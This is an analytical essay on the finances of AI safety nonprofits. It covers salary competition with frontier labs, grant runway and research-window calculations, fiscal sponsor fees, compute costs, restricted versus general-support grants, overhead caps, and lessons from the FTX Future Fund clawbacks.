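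Before a laboratory goes public, someone choosing between it and a nonprofit can reasonably treat its shares as a gamble. Anthropic's shares now have a daily price, and staff can start to sell. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day, and that another 35 percent becomes eligible after the company reports its 2026 results. For the average holding, 10 percent is about $4.4 million, or more than 12 years of pay at METR's midpoint. The price is still volatile. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 two days later, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), which also lists further releases of locked-up shares in December, January and February.

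Most of this wealth will not affect nonprofit hiring until 2027. The Associated Press reports that many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until the spring. After that, some of them could afford to work for a nonprofit at almost any salary, or to fund a new organization themselves. Employees who leave usually lose any awards they have not yet earned, so those with large unearned awards will still have a strong reason to stay.

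People who join Anthropic now get shares in a company already worth more than a trillion dollars, so they can't expect the growth that made earlier employees rich. A nonprofit's offer to them probably competes with something like the $1.28 million average, which is still hard to match.

### The case for paying competitive salaries

Project Tailwind's policy is to pay well. Coefficient Giving tells applicants that talent is the most important constraint on what they can achieve. It wants budgets that pay founders enough to concentrate on the work and let them "compete for top talent" when they hire. It also asks people whose main worry is pay to get in touch anyway, because it can usually solve that problem.

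Resolution has followed that policy about as far as any nonprofit. It describes its pay as well above nonprofit and academic norms, but says it will not match frontier-laboratory equity. Its lowest advertised salary, even for a philosophy post, is nearly five times Epoch AI's figure for a postdoc. Its level 7 salary is almost as high as the typical laboratory researcher's total pay, though someone at that level could presumably earn far more at a laboratory. METR's *Careers* advertises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs" and a pension match of up to 8 percent of salary, but does not mention equity.

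The best evidence for paying high salaries comes from interviews that MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers, held in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors, so organizations turn away promising candidates even when they have money. If a new group needs one such person before it can usefully employ anyone else, saving $100,000 on that salary makes little sense.

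MATS Research calls its report a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study, and the report gives no pay figures. It does not show that higher salaries would produce more senior researchers. In the short run, they may mostly move existing researchers between organizations. Resolution's founders left the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, which both advertised much lower pay, though they may have left mainly for a larger budget or the freedom to set their own agenda. But when one funder pays for higher salaries at several nonprofits, some of its money goes toward its own grantees outbidding each other for staff.

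Matching the cash salaries of frontier laboratories does not make hiring easy. METR offered $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate for a research post paying $250,000 to $450,000, which suggests that advertising the salary was not enough to fill it. The reason might be the lack of equity or a shortage of suitable people.

### Does lower pay select for commitment?

Many people in charities believe that a modest salary filters out candidates who care mostly about money. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) makes a related case that scientific institutions in general should build collaborative, mission-driven structures and stop chasing top talent with enormous pay packages.

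Some cases suggest that people will work for much less than frontier laboratories pay. The UK institute staffs technical teams on salaries far below Anthropic's, and Timaeus recruited researchers good enough to help found Resolution. Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and started nonprofits. Very high pay also doesn't always keep people. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta after one year despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

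These anecdotes all concern people who made unusual choices. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many candidates decline safety jobs over pay, or on what those who accept earned before. Without them, it is impossible to tell whether people who accept low salaries are more committed or just have fewer offers, more savings or no children to support. Savings will matter more after the Anthropic listing. A nonprofit that pays $80,000 could attract former laboratory staff who are already rich, while a committed researcher who has to pay rent in Berkeley could not afford to join.

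Employers also have better ways to judge commitment than offering low pay. Managers interviewed by MATS Research rely most on their own experience working with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation, and they value fellowships because these let them watch people for months. METR often brings candidates in for a paid trial of about two days. Resolution asks applicants to explain their motivation in a cover letter, then pays them for a work test. According to Fore, even Anthropic tries to hire people motivated by the work rather than the money, and it pays them over a million dollars a year. Low pay probably adds little to these methods, if anything, and it loses employers good candidates who need the money.

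### More researchers per dollar

Counting salaries alone, a million dollars pays almost three researchers for a year at METR's midpoint salary and more than eight at Timaeus's. A group that has to run many similar experiments or read thousands of model transcripts may well get more done with eight competent people than with three excellent ones.

Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt that several very good researchers can replace an outstanding one in research that depends on judgment. Suppose a laboratory can run only ten large experiments at a time, and an outstanding researcher learns something from three of them while a very good one learns something from two. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much if they all pick the same two. Safety nonprofits have even less computing power than the laboratories, so they can waste even fewer experiments.

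The same analysis weakens the case for paying top salaries. The economist Sherwin Rosen used the term "superstar effect" for the way small differences in ability produce very large differences in pay when one person's work can reach a huge market and several weaker workers can't easily replace a better one. A researcher at OpenAI can improve a product with close to a billion users, so the company will pay a great deal for a slight edge. Competition between companies may push pay up further, beyond what the work is worth to society. A researcher who earns ten times as much may therefore be much less than ten times as good, and a nonprofit that hires someone just below the top may lose very little quality and save most of the money. Epoch AI admits that it has no good way to measure the quality of researchers, so the size of the loss is a guess.

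The interviews by MATS Research give reasons not to hire many juniors. Teams without enough senior staff can't supervise them, and the organizations interviewed expect AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. The savings from lower pay are therefore most useful to a group that already has someone able to direct the work. New organizations often have only their founders, who are also raising money and doing the accounts.

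### Higher salaries and dependence on one funder

Five researchers cost $1.73 million a year in salaries at Resolution's level 4 and $600,000 at Timaeus's midpoint. The median award in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round was $240,500. Two or three awards of that size would cover a year of salaries for the cheaper team. The more expensive team would need more than seven, so in practice it would need Coefficient Giving or one of the few other funders that can make a grant large enough to cover its salaries.

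Resolution accepts relying on a single funder, Coefficient Giving, at the start, and hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources once it has results to show. Its grant is large enough to give it time to do so. A team with nine months of pre-seed money has far less time, and high salaries use up that money faster. If the funder declines to renew, the founders must either persuade several smaller funders to take on a payroll none of them would have chosen, or cut the pay of people they have just hired.

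I find this the most convincing argument for restraint, though it is an argument from arithmetic.

There is no published case of a safety organization closing because its salaries were too high for other funders. Founders can also reduce this risk by paying well for one or two senior posts and keeping the rest of the payroll at a level that smaller funders could take over. Coefficient Giving's advice on salaries suits teams it already funds. Founders who start on $50,000 to $300,000 from Catalyze Impact's funding circle could not hire one researcher for a full year at the midpoint of METR's salary range.

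## How a grant amount becomes months of work

Three salaries of $130,000 come to $390,000 a year, so a $600,000 grant would cover them for about a year and a half. But the grant also has to cover a sponsor's fee, employer taxes, benefits and running costs, so a realistic budget uses it up in twelve months. The team may have only four of those months to produce results for its next application.

### The worked budget

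For a team with a fiscal sponsor, the runway calculation starts by taking off the sponsor's fee:

Runway = (grant − sponsor's fee) ÷ monthly spending

Suppose a founder and two colleagues receive $600,000 through a sponsor that charges 6 percent. The fee is $36,000, which leaves $564,000. Each person earns $130,000, roughly the middle of the range at the remote nonprofits described above. Employer taxes and benefits add 25 percent, so payroll is $487,500 a year, or $40,625 a month. Computing, office space, legal advice and an audit cost another $6,375 a month. That brings spending to $47,000 a month, so the $564,000 lasts 12 months.

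A second calculation gives the research window, the time in which a hired team can produce results before the next application is due:

Research window = runway − months spent hiring − months from the next application to its payment

If hiring takes three months of a year-long grant and a renewal takes five, the team has four months to do research before it applies for the renewal. It keeps working while it waits, but anything it finds in those five months comes too late for the application, so the funder will judge the grant largely on the first four months of research.

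A 24-month grant at the same rate of spending costs $1.2 million and leaves 16 months for research. Doubling the grant quadruples the research time because hiring and renewal still take eight months in total. Project Tailwind's pre-seed grants last 9 to 18 months, so the same eight months would leave one to ten months for research.

With salaries of $300,000, close to what Resolution pays its researchers, monthly spending rises to $100,125 and the runway falls to about 5.6 months. The founder would have to apply for renewal within three weeks of receiving the money, more than two months before the new colleagues started. Covering a full year at those salaries would take a grant of about $1.28 million.

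### Sponsor fees and on-costs

Six percent is near the low end of what sponsors charge. Ashgro's *FAQs* give a range of 5 to 10 percent of a project's revenue, and Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* gives about 7 percent of spending. Tides, which sponsors charities of all kinds, charges 9 percent, or 15 percent on government money. The example grant lasts 11.5 months at 10 percent and 12.1 months at 5 percent, so the choice of sponsor changes the runway only slightly.

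The fee also replaces some of the other costs. Ashgro employs the project lead and does the accounting, legal and tax work, so a sponsored team can take most of the audit and some of the legal costs out of its $6,375. Convergence runs payroll and bookkeeping too, but it accepts only projects that spend at least $100,000 a year. Tides says a well-run independent nonprofit spends 20 to 30 percent of its revenue on administration. Tides sells sponsorship, so the figure may be high, but $36,000 would certainly not pay for a full-time operations manager. Sponsorship becomes less attractive once an organization needs several operations staff, according to *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, whose author works for a team that provides such services.

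A donation platform may deduct its own fee before the sponsor does. Manifund takes 5 percent of donations made through its platform, so if a sponsor then took 6 percent, $535,800 of a $600,000 donation would reach the project. Lightcone Commons instead adds its 5 percent on top of the grant, so the donor pays it.

On-costs of 25 percent are reasonable for an American team. Employers pay 7.65 percent in payroll taxes on most salaries, and health insurance and a pension contribution can account for the rest. The percentage should be lower for a $300,000 salary, since the larger part of the payroll tax applies only up to a ceiling and health insurance costs about the same for everyone. But even with on-costs of 15 percent, the expensive team's grant lasts only 6.1 months.

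Two published budgets differ widely in cost per person. Apart Research, a small safety research group, put its costs at $954,800 for twelve months with eight full-time staff, according to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?*. Staff took 73 percent of that, research costs and travel 16 percent, and indirect costs and sponsorship 11 percent. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, budgets $4.1 million in 2026 for the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff, according to its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). With all costs included, that is about $119,000 per person per year at Apart and $317,000 at Forethought. The example's $200,000 is between the two. A $600,000 grant would pay for five years of one person's work at Apart's rate and less than two at Forethought's.

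### Hiring, and why average spending misleads

Three months is a reasonable guess for hiring, though perhaps optimistic. Forethought advertised research posts in October 2025 and was still assessing candidates when it published its appeal for 2026, even though it had a strong pool of applicants and, on its baseline budget, money until the following December. A new alignment team in London hired faster. It had eight members when Arcadia Impact's *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* described its first four months. However, it started inside an existing organization and worked closely with the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, advantages that two unknown founders would lack.

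New staff also need time to become useful. *There should be more AI safety orgs* points out that employers in almost all normal industries expect hires to contribute little in their first couple of months. Allowing two months for this would cut the example's window from four months to two.

The example is too pessimistic in assuming that all three people are paid from the first day, since two of them do not start until the fourth month. If only the founder draws a salary at first, spending is about $19,900 a month for three months and $47,000 a month after that. The grant then lasts 13.7 months, and the window grows to 5.7 months.

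Founders can also overestimate their runway by dividing the money left by their average spending instead of their current spending. After six months, the team has spent an average of about $33,500 a month and has $363,250 left. That average suggests almost eleven months of runway, but at the current rate the money will last 7.7 months. If a renewal takes five months, a founder who relied on the average would plan to apply in about six months, and the money would run out more than three months before the renewal arrived.

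Forethought used its projected spending rate for the end of 2026, not its average for the year, to work out how much it needed to reach June 2027. It asked for $2.4 million to cover about six months on its baseline budget, or roughly $400,000 a month. Using its 2026 average of about $342,000 a month would have underestimated the amount it needed.

### How long a renewal takes

The five months allowed for renewal would cover a fairly slow case at Coefficient Giving. The stages described earlier add up to about two to four months for an ordinary grant to an American nonprofit, and five to seven months for a complex or multi-year one. A renewal may also start late. In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of Coefficient's grantmakers says that some organizations are waiting for renewal or expansion but that Coefficient lacks the staff to investigate them soon.

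The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is slower. A team that applied by the April 2026 deadline might not receive its money until the end of December, more than eight months later. If renewal takes eight months, the window in the example shrinks to one month.

Other funders are quicker but usually give less. Manifund's survey lists a decision time of about four weeks for BlueDot Impact's seed grants, which run from $20,000 to $200,000. It lists six to eight weeks for the Transformative AI Fund, which warns that responses are currently taking longer. After a 6 percent fee, BlueDot's maximum would pay the example team for four months, which is enough to cover a gap while a larger funder decides but not to replace the larger grant.

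Funders also miss their published timetables. Schmidt Sciences planned to decide on two of its 2026 AI safety calls by summer but had announced no recipients by November 1. Founders should probably allow five months by default and apply to a second funder at the same time.

### Reserves, closing costs and currencies

The formula assumes that the team spends its last dollar on the last day of the grant. Most established groups try to avoid this. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from AI, aims to hold twelve months of reserves. A new team can't do that on a first grant, because twelve months of reserves would take the entire $564,000. Even three months would take $141,000, a quarter of the grant, and cut the example's research window from four months to one.

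A founder may not be free to save part of a grant for later. If unspent money goes back to the funder when the grant ends, savings protect the team only until then. To build a lasting reserve, the organization needs money with no end date or income from another source.

Closing down properly also costs money. Staff need notice and perhaps severance pay, someone has to prepare final accounts, and unfinished research is worth little unless the team writes it up. A month's notice and a month's severance for three people come to $81,250, which happens to equal what the team saved by not paying two of its staff until the fourth month. A founder who intends to close responsibly should therefore still plan on 12 months, even with staggered starts. Sponsors can handle some of the work (Convergence, for example, offers to take staff off the payroll), but the project still has to pay for it.

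Teams outside the United States also carry an exchange-rate risk, because the largest funders award grants in dollars. If a London team pays all its costs in pounds and the pound rises 10 percent against the dollar, its monthly spending rises from $47,000 to $51,700. Its runway drops by about a month, to 10.9 months, and the window shrinks by more than a quarter. The simplest protection is to convert much of the grant into pounds when it arrives. The team then gives up any gain on that money if the pound falls, but most small charities should be happy to accept that.

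### Compute and the cost of research agents

The weakest assumption in the example is the $6,375 for non-staff costs. That might suit a policy group, but a technical team needs compute, meaning rented processors and paid access to AI models, and the amount that funders and training programmes allow for it has risen quickly.

MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, gave each fellow $12,000 for compute over twelve weeks in summer 2026, or about $4,300 a month. It raised this to $8,000 a month in autumn 2026, and to as much as $16,000 a month for fellows on technical tracks in winter 2027. Stipends rose only from about $5,400 a month in the summer to $6,400 in the winter, so compute went from about 80 percent of the stipend to a maximum of 250 percent. MATS also pays for housing and meals, so a fellow costs more than the stipend implies. Anthropic allows its own safety fellows about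 $15,000 a month for compute, a little less than their stipend of $3,850 a week.

If each person in the example used $8,000 of compute a month on top of the existing costs, the grant would last 7.9 months. At $16,000 it would last 5.9 months, only slightly longer than with salaries of $300,000. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in the original example.

| Change to the example | Monthly spending | Runway in months | Research window in months |
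|---|---|---|---|
| None | $47,000 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Grant of $1.2m | $47,000 | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| Sponsor's fee of 10 percent | $47,000 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| New staff need two months to learn | $47,000 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| Renewal takes eight months | $47,000 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| Three months' reserve | $47,000 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Salaries of $300,000 | $100,125 | 5.6 | None |
| Compute of $8,000 a person | $71,000 | 7.9 | None |
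| Compute of $16,000 a person | $95,000 | 5.9 | None |

Fellowship allowances are a better guide to what researchers might use than to what every organization must spend. Ordinary use of AI for programming costs little. Anthropic estimates that its coding agent, Claude Code, costs companies an average of $150 to $250 per developer each month, which would shorten the example's runway by less than a week. Heavy use can cost far more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 of AI models a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. A nonprofit would pay those prices, though OpenAI doesn't for its own models.

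Falling prices have not made these bills smaller, because people give cheaper and better models more to do. The average price of a million tokens, the units of text AI companies bill by, fell from over $2 in June 2026 to 99 cents in early September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* (2026). Yet Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and had to cap its employees' use. Anthropic's estimate for an average Claude Code user has risen from $6 a day in an earlier version of *Manage costs effectively* to about $13.

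A small team mainly has to choose between hiring another person and buying more work from AI agents. A researcher on a $130,000 salary costs about $645 per working day with on-costs, close to the daily cost of the tokens OpenAI's median researcher uses. OpenAI's research organization now gets 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. But agents still need supervision: people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning is also only a tiny part of the work OpenAI's researchers give to agents. Agents can therefore replace some of the programming and routine experiments that a junior employee would do, if someone on the team can choose the questions and check the answers.

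Where the founders can do that, spending on agents may lengthen the research window, because they don't have to hire anyone. Suppose two founders on salaries of $130,000 each use $600 of tokens a day and hire no one. Their $600,000 grant lasts 9.6 months and leaves a research window of 4.6 months. With the same grant, a founder who hires two colleagues in the fourth month and gives everyone the same token budget has 8.5 months of runway and a window of about two weeks. The team of two can also cut its token spending immediately if a renewal is late, which is much harder to do with a payroll.

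Other funders can pay for some of the compute. The company Mercor, for example, has a $5 million fund that covers the cost of commercial models for researchers at institutions in the United States and Britain, according to Manifund's survey. Founders can't rely on winning such support before they hire, so the main grant should normally cover the core project's compute.

After these corrections, the original $600,000 looks small for a technical team of three. If compute is $8,000 per person, two colleagues start in the fourth month and renewal takes five months, a full year of research requires a 20-month grant of about $1.37 million. That amount is within Tailwind's pre-seed range, but the duration is two months over its limit. SFF's median award in 2025 would fund the same team for only about five months if the team had no other funder.

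## Restricted grants and general operating support

A team with a restricted grant can run out of usable money months before it has spent all its cash. Suppose a team has $400,000 in the bank and spends $47,000 a month. A funder gave $300,000 of that money for a project on testing AI models, and the team can charge $25,000 of its monthly costs to the project. The other $100,000 is general operating support and has to cover the remaining $22,000 a month, so it runs out after about 4.5 months. The team then still has about $186,000, but it may not spend that on the rent or on a colleague who works on something else. If the full $400,000 were general support, it would cover all the team's costs for about 8.5 months.

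### What a restriction does in law and in the accounts

English law enforces a grant's stated purpose strictly. The law firm Foot Anstey's *Restricted funds* explains that a restricted fund is in effect a small charity inside the larger one. Spending the fund on anything other than its stated purpose is a breach of trust, even if the charity could otherwise have paid for the same thing.

American nonprofits divide their net assets into those with donor restrictions and those without, under a 2016 accounting standard described by the Journal of Accountancy. Only a donor can create a restriction, as the accounting firm ORBA points out. If founders set aside $50,000 of general support for a conference, they can later spend it on something else, which they couldn't do if a donor had given the money for the conference. ORBA also warns that ordinary accounting software may not track restricted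 spending easily, so someone has to keep a separate record. In a team of three, a founder or the fiscal sponsor usually does this.

A grantee needs the funder's permission to change the purpose of a restricted grant. In *We received a grant for a specific purpose*, Tides, a fiscal sponsor and grantmaker, tells its grantees to ask in writing beforehand and warns that it may refuse. Coefficient Giving has grantees take significant changes in budget or activities to their program officer, and it sometimes has to amend the grant documents.

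The other big difference is how the two types of grant treat unspent money. One part of Coefficient's guidance applies its rule on returning leftover money only to restricted grants, while another part applies it to any award with a termination date. Founders with general support should check their agreement for a termination date before counting on a reserve.

### Overhead limits

Restricted grants often limit overhead. Coefficient usually allows 15 percent of direct costs, which is fairly generous for the field. The *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) of Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds several emerging technologies, allows 10 percent of direct research costs, and only for overhead that directly supports the funded work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) also sets a 10 percent limit. Schmidt Sciences sets the same limit in a 2026 joint call, the Cooperative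 AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, but calculates it on the whole award.

Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* gives the example of a $110 grant with $10 of overhead, which is 10 percent of the $100 of direct costs. If overhead is limited to 10 percent of direct costs, it can therefore be at most 9.1 percent of the total grant. The table applies each limit to a $600,000 grant.

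| Funder | Limit | Most overhead allowed | Left after a 6 percent sponsor's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, nonprofits | 15% of direct costs | $78,261 | $42,261 |
| Schmidt Sciences, joint call | 10% of the award | $60,000 | $24,000 |
| Foresight Institute and Cooperative AI Foundation | 10% of direct costs | $54,545 | $18,545 |

The last column assumes that the funder counts the sponsor's fee as overhead, which founders should ask about before they apply. A sponsor that charges 10 percent of revenue, the top of Ashgro's range, takes $60,000. If that counts as overhead, it exceeds Foresight's limit before the team has paid for insurance or an accountant.

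Research on the wider nonprofit sector suggests that such limits are well below what organizations spend. For *Pay-What-It-Takes Philanthropy* (2016), Jeri Eckhart-Queenan, Michael Etzel and Sridhar Prasad of the consultancy Bridgespan examined 20 established nonprofits and found that indirect costs ranged from 21 to 89 percent of direct costs, with a median of 40 percent. *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (2009), by Ann Goggins Gregory and Don Howard, described four youth charities that reported overhead of 13 to 22 percent when the true figures were 17 to 35 percent. Gregory and Howard argue that funders expect unrealistically low overhead, charities cut back or under-report to match, and the reports then confirm the funders' expectations.

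A sponsor provides most of the administration for a group of three, so the group's costs differ from a median charity's. Apart Research's budget is a closer comparison. Its indirect costs and sponsorship took 11 percent of the total, or about 12 percent of direct costs, which is within Coefficient's limit but above Foresight's. A small group that leaves its sponsor would probably find even 15 percent tight, since an audit costs about as much for three people as for ten.

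Some funders also offer non-cash support. Foresight Institute's 2026 call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, typically gives $30,000 to $100,000, so even a $100,000 grant includes at most $9,091 of overhead. But grantees can also apply for compute and for office space in San Francisco or Berlin, which would save a new team two of its larger expenses.

### A wrong idea in month four

The three-person team from the runway example has $564,000 after its sponsor's fee and spends $47,000 a month. It is working on a method for recognizing deceptive models from their internal activity. At the end of month four, the founders discover that their promising early results came from a quirk in their test data and that the method doesn't work. They have $376,000 left, enough for eight months.

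If the grant is restricted to developing that method, the team can pay people to finish the experiments and write up the failure. The founders need the funder's approval to start on a different method, so they write a new plan and budget and wait. Each month of waiting uses an eighth of the remaining money. If the funder refuses, the team must return whatever it has not spent or committed by contract, and three people lose their jobs after honestly reporting that the method failed.

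Most grantmakers would probably approve a sensible change to a restricted grant, since they judged a new team mainly on its people. However, no AI safety funder seems to publish how often it refuses such changes, and founders who fear a refusal have a reason to delay telling the funder that their plans need to change.

A broader restriction causes much less trouble. If the grant agreement describes research into ways of detecting deceptive models, work on a method that fails is still covered. The team can try another method immediately and needs permission only to work on a different subject.

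With general support, an independent charity could drop deception research and start testing models for dangerous abilities without outside approval. It would tell the funder at the next regular call. The money still has to serve the charity's own purposes, so the founders couldn't spend it on an ordinary commercial product. If the funder dislikes the new direction, its main remedy is to decline the next grant.

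### What "general support" means in practice

All 88 awards in the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) are labeled "general support". For 48 of them, or 55 percent, that is the whole label. These awards total $20.6 million, 60 percent of the money. The other 40, worth $13.7 million, are for general support of a named project, team or researcher, and nearly all of that money goes to a host institution.

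Such an award is restricted for the host. RAND received a recommendation of $1,022,000 for its Technology and Security Policy Center and can't use the money for its health care research. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, is the legal recipient of five awards totalling $2.5 million, but only $1.3 million is for its own use. The rest is for the work of AI Lab Watch, Missing Measures, John Wentworth and David Lorell.

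Researchers working under a sponsor get most of the flexibility of general support. They can change method, hire a different person or buy more compute without asking SFF, but they don't legally control the money. The sponsor usually employs the staff, signs the contracts and has the final say on spending, partly because American tax rules require a charity that funds a project without charitable status to keep control of how the money is used. If the founders later set up their own charity, they need the sponsor to transfer the balance.

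Sponsored projects also depend on their sponsor's survival. The Open Collective Foundation, which sponsored several hundred American projects, announced in February 2024 that it would dissolve by the end of the year, so all of them had to move elsewhere.

Other funders label grants less consistently. Open Philanthropy's *SeedAI — General Support* (2025) records $1,610,178 for a policy nonprofit, "including its work on" AI testing and on technologies that reduce risk. The word "including" suggests that these are examples of what the grant covers, not limits on it. Open Philanthropy also lists $1,557,000 for Timaeus under "Operating Expenses", and $461,069 for Training for Good under a title that combines operating costs with a policy fellowship. A grant's public title doesn't settle what the grantee may do, so founders have to read the agreement.

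Project Tailwind's pre-seed grants are usually for research or planning, probably because some recipients don't yet have an organization whose operations a grant could support. Part of Coefficient's money also passes through a private foundation, the Good Ventures Foundation. US law lets a private foundation pay individuals for research if the grant has a specific objective, such as producing a report, and the foundation follows procedures that the IRS approved in advance. Those procedures must include supervising the grantee. Producing a plan for a new organization counts as a specific objective.

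In this case the restriction probably doesn't limit founders much, since Coefficient Giving expects them to test ideas. A founder who abandons an idea in month four has used a planning grant roughly as intended.

### Evidence from MacKenzie Scott's gifts

The largest example of unrestricted giving comes from outside AI safety. Since 2019 the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott has given more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organizations, with few or no limits on when they must spend it, according to the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Breaking the Mold* (2025). The center, which studies foundations and their grantees, followed the recipients for three years.

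The Center for Effective Philanthropy surveyed more than 700 recipients of MacKenzie Scott's gifts in the first year of its study and received 277 responses, Fortune (2022) reported. Nearly 90 percent of respondents had never received a larger unrestricted gift. The final report analysed responses from 813 nonprofit leaders and 243 foundation leaders. It also compared the 2019 to 2023 tax filings of more than 1,000 organizations, including some that had received a gift from Scott and similar ones that had not.

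Recipients became financially stronger, and their leaders reported better programme results, more confidence and less burnout. Many foundation leaders had worried that small organizations couldn't manage so much money, that other donors would withdraw, or that recipients would face a "funding cliff" once they had spent it. The center found little sign of these problems but cautioned that the full effects could take decades to understand (Fortune, 2025).

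The tax filings make the financial findings fairly convincing. The evidence on programmes and burnout is weaker because it comes from people who had just received the largest gift of their careers. Scott's advisers also chose the recipients after private vetting, so the recipients may have been better run than organizations with similar tax filings. The gifts were both very large and unrestricted, so it is impossible to tell how much of the benefit came from the lack of restrictions and how much from the amount.

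That last problem matters most for a three-person research group. Panorama Global, which analyses Scott's giving each year, puts the average gift in 2025 at $38.5 million, more than a hundred times SFF's median award. An established charity with other income can put such a gift into reserves, but a new team will spend $240,000 on salaries within months, whether or not the grant is restricted. It will then face a funding cliff when the grant ends. Scott's recipients also had years of results already, so they did not have to prove themselves.

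The findings that apply to new organizations are more modest. Unrestricted money can pay for an accountant or a change of plan, and the feared misuse did not appear on a large scale. A founder could reasonably cite the study to ask for fewer restrictions, but it provides almost no evidence on whether a team with no track record will do better research without them.

### The funder's case for restriction

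Some funders must attach conditions to their grants. When an American private foundation gives to an organization that isn't a public charity, it usually has to exercise "expenditure responsibility". According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, the foundation must investigate the recipient beforehand and obtain a signed agreement to repay misspent money, keep records, report every year and not spend the grant on lobbying. A foundation that neglects any of this owes tax on the grant. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) adds that some recipients without charitable status must hold the money in a separate fund, so a safety company could not mix it with its revenue.

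English rules also treat charities and companies differently. The Charity Commission's *Making grants to charities and other organisations* (2026) says that a charity can make an unrestricted grant to another charity with the same or narrower purposes. If the recipient is a company, or a charity with wider purposes, the grant has to be restricted. A London team that registers as a company because it is faster therefore cannot receive unrestricted grants from English charities.

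None of this requires a narrow research plan. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Expenditure Responsibility, including for PF International Grantmaking* explains that even a grant under expenditure responsibility can be for general support of the recipient, provided the use is charitable. The law requires the reports and the promise to repay, but tying a team to one method is the funder's choice.

AI safety funders may have good reasons to restrict grants. They worry that a grantee will end up making dangerous systems more capable, and general support gives them little control over that. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years in general support for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. OpenAI later became one of the leading commercial developers of such systems. Open Philanthropy got a board seat, and it had said that the partnership mattered more to it than the money.

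A restriction might not have changed much at OpenAI, which had other donors. An organization with several sources of income can spend a restricted grant on work it would have done anyway and use the money this frees for something else. A new team whose only funding is a single grant cannot do this, so restrictions have the most effect on the organizations that most need to change direction.

Funders also know less about a new team. They can trust METR with general support because they have seen what METR does with it. With a new team, they have mainly a proposal to judge, and restricting the grant to that proposal is one way to make sure the team does roughly what it promised. A broad purpose with specific exclusions would probably be a better compromise for a first grant. For example, an agreement could cover any research on controlling untrusted models but rule out publishing methods for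 training stronger ones.

### Clawback and the FTX Future Fund

A clawback is a demand that a recipient return money it has already received, usually because it misused a restricted grant. If a grantee diverts money, the IRS expects the foundation to take reasonable steps to recover it and to suspend further payments, so the foundation can't overlook the problem. A team that spends the grant on its stated purpose and keeps its receipts is unlikely to face this kind of clawback.

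The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX exposed grantees to clawbacks even if they had done nothing wrong. The exchange's charitable arm launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 and reported about $132 million in grants and investments by the end of June, including many for AI safety. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. The fund's staff resigned that week and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost their funding.

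Grantees who had already been paid worried instead that they might have to return the money. American bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate to recover payments from the two years before the filing if the company intended to defraud its creditors, or if it was insolvent and received less than fair value in return. Unlike a landlord who accepts rent, a charity that accepts a gift usually gives nothing in exchange. The fund was less than nine months old, so every payment it had made fell within the two years. Grantees faced this risk even if their grants were for general support or they had already spent the money.

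Several organizations gave the money back. The Alignment Research Center said it would return its $1.25 million because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, the host of several effective altruism projects, agreed in 2023 to pay the estate about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. The estate also asked the bankruptcy court to let it seek information from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million. The estate had until November 2024 to sue, so recipients could spend two years not knowing whether they could keep the money.

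A three-person team in that position would have had to stop work if it held back the full amount, and would have been left with a debt if it spent the money and the estate sued. People who had taken grants in their own names risked their personal assets, whereas a claim against a company or charity is normally limited to its own assets. For projects under a host, the claim fell on the host but could drain the account they all relied on.

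A fall in AI share prices would not by itself put today's grantees in the same position. A bankruptcy estate can generally recover a gift only if the donor was insolvent or acting fraudulently when making it, so grantees can usually keep money from a solvent, honest donor who later loses everything. Money promised but not yet paid is much less safe.

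## Payment in instalments and renewal tied to milestones

The alignment nonprofit Resolution began work in June 2026 and announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving in July. That is about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit, according to Pirate Wires (2026). The base grant is $108 million, and Resolution receives the other $52 million, nearly a third of the total, only if it meets conditions on hiring success and compute needs. Much smaller grants can carry similar conditions, but a team of three would not have such a large base grant to rely on if it missed them.

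### Four ways to spread payments

With scheduled instalments, the funder sets the amounts and dates at the start and pays as long as the grantee keeps to the agreement. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) comes close to this. Li (2026) notes in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* that NIH generally fixes the amount for each project year when it makes the award. NIH uses investigators' annual progress reports to decide whether to continue funding, but the reports don't change the amount.

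With conditional instalments, the funder promises a sum but holds some of it back until a condition is met. Resolution's $52 million works this way. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* describes smaller grants, typically from $10,000 to over $300,000. The institute may pay for longer or larger projects in tranches, with later payments depending on progress. Grantees send brief updates on their spending and their progress towards the agreed milestones.

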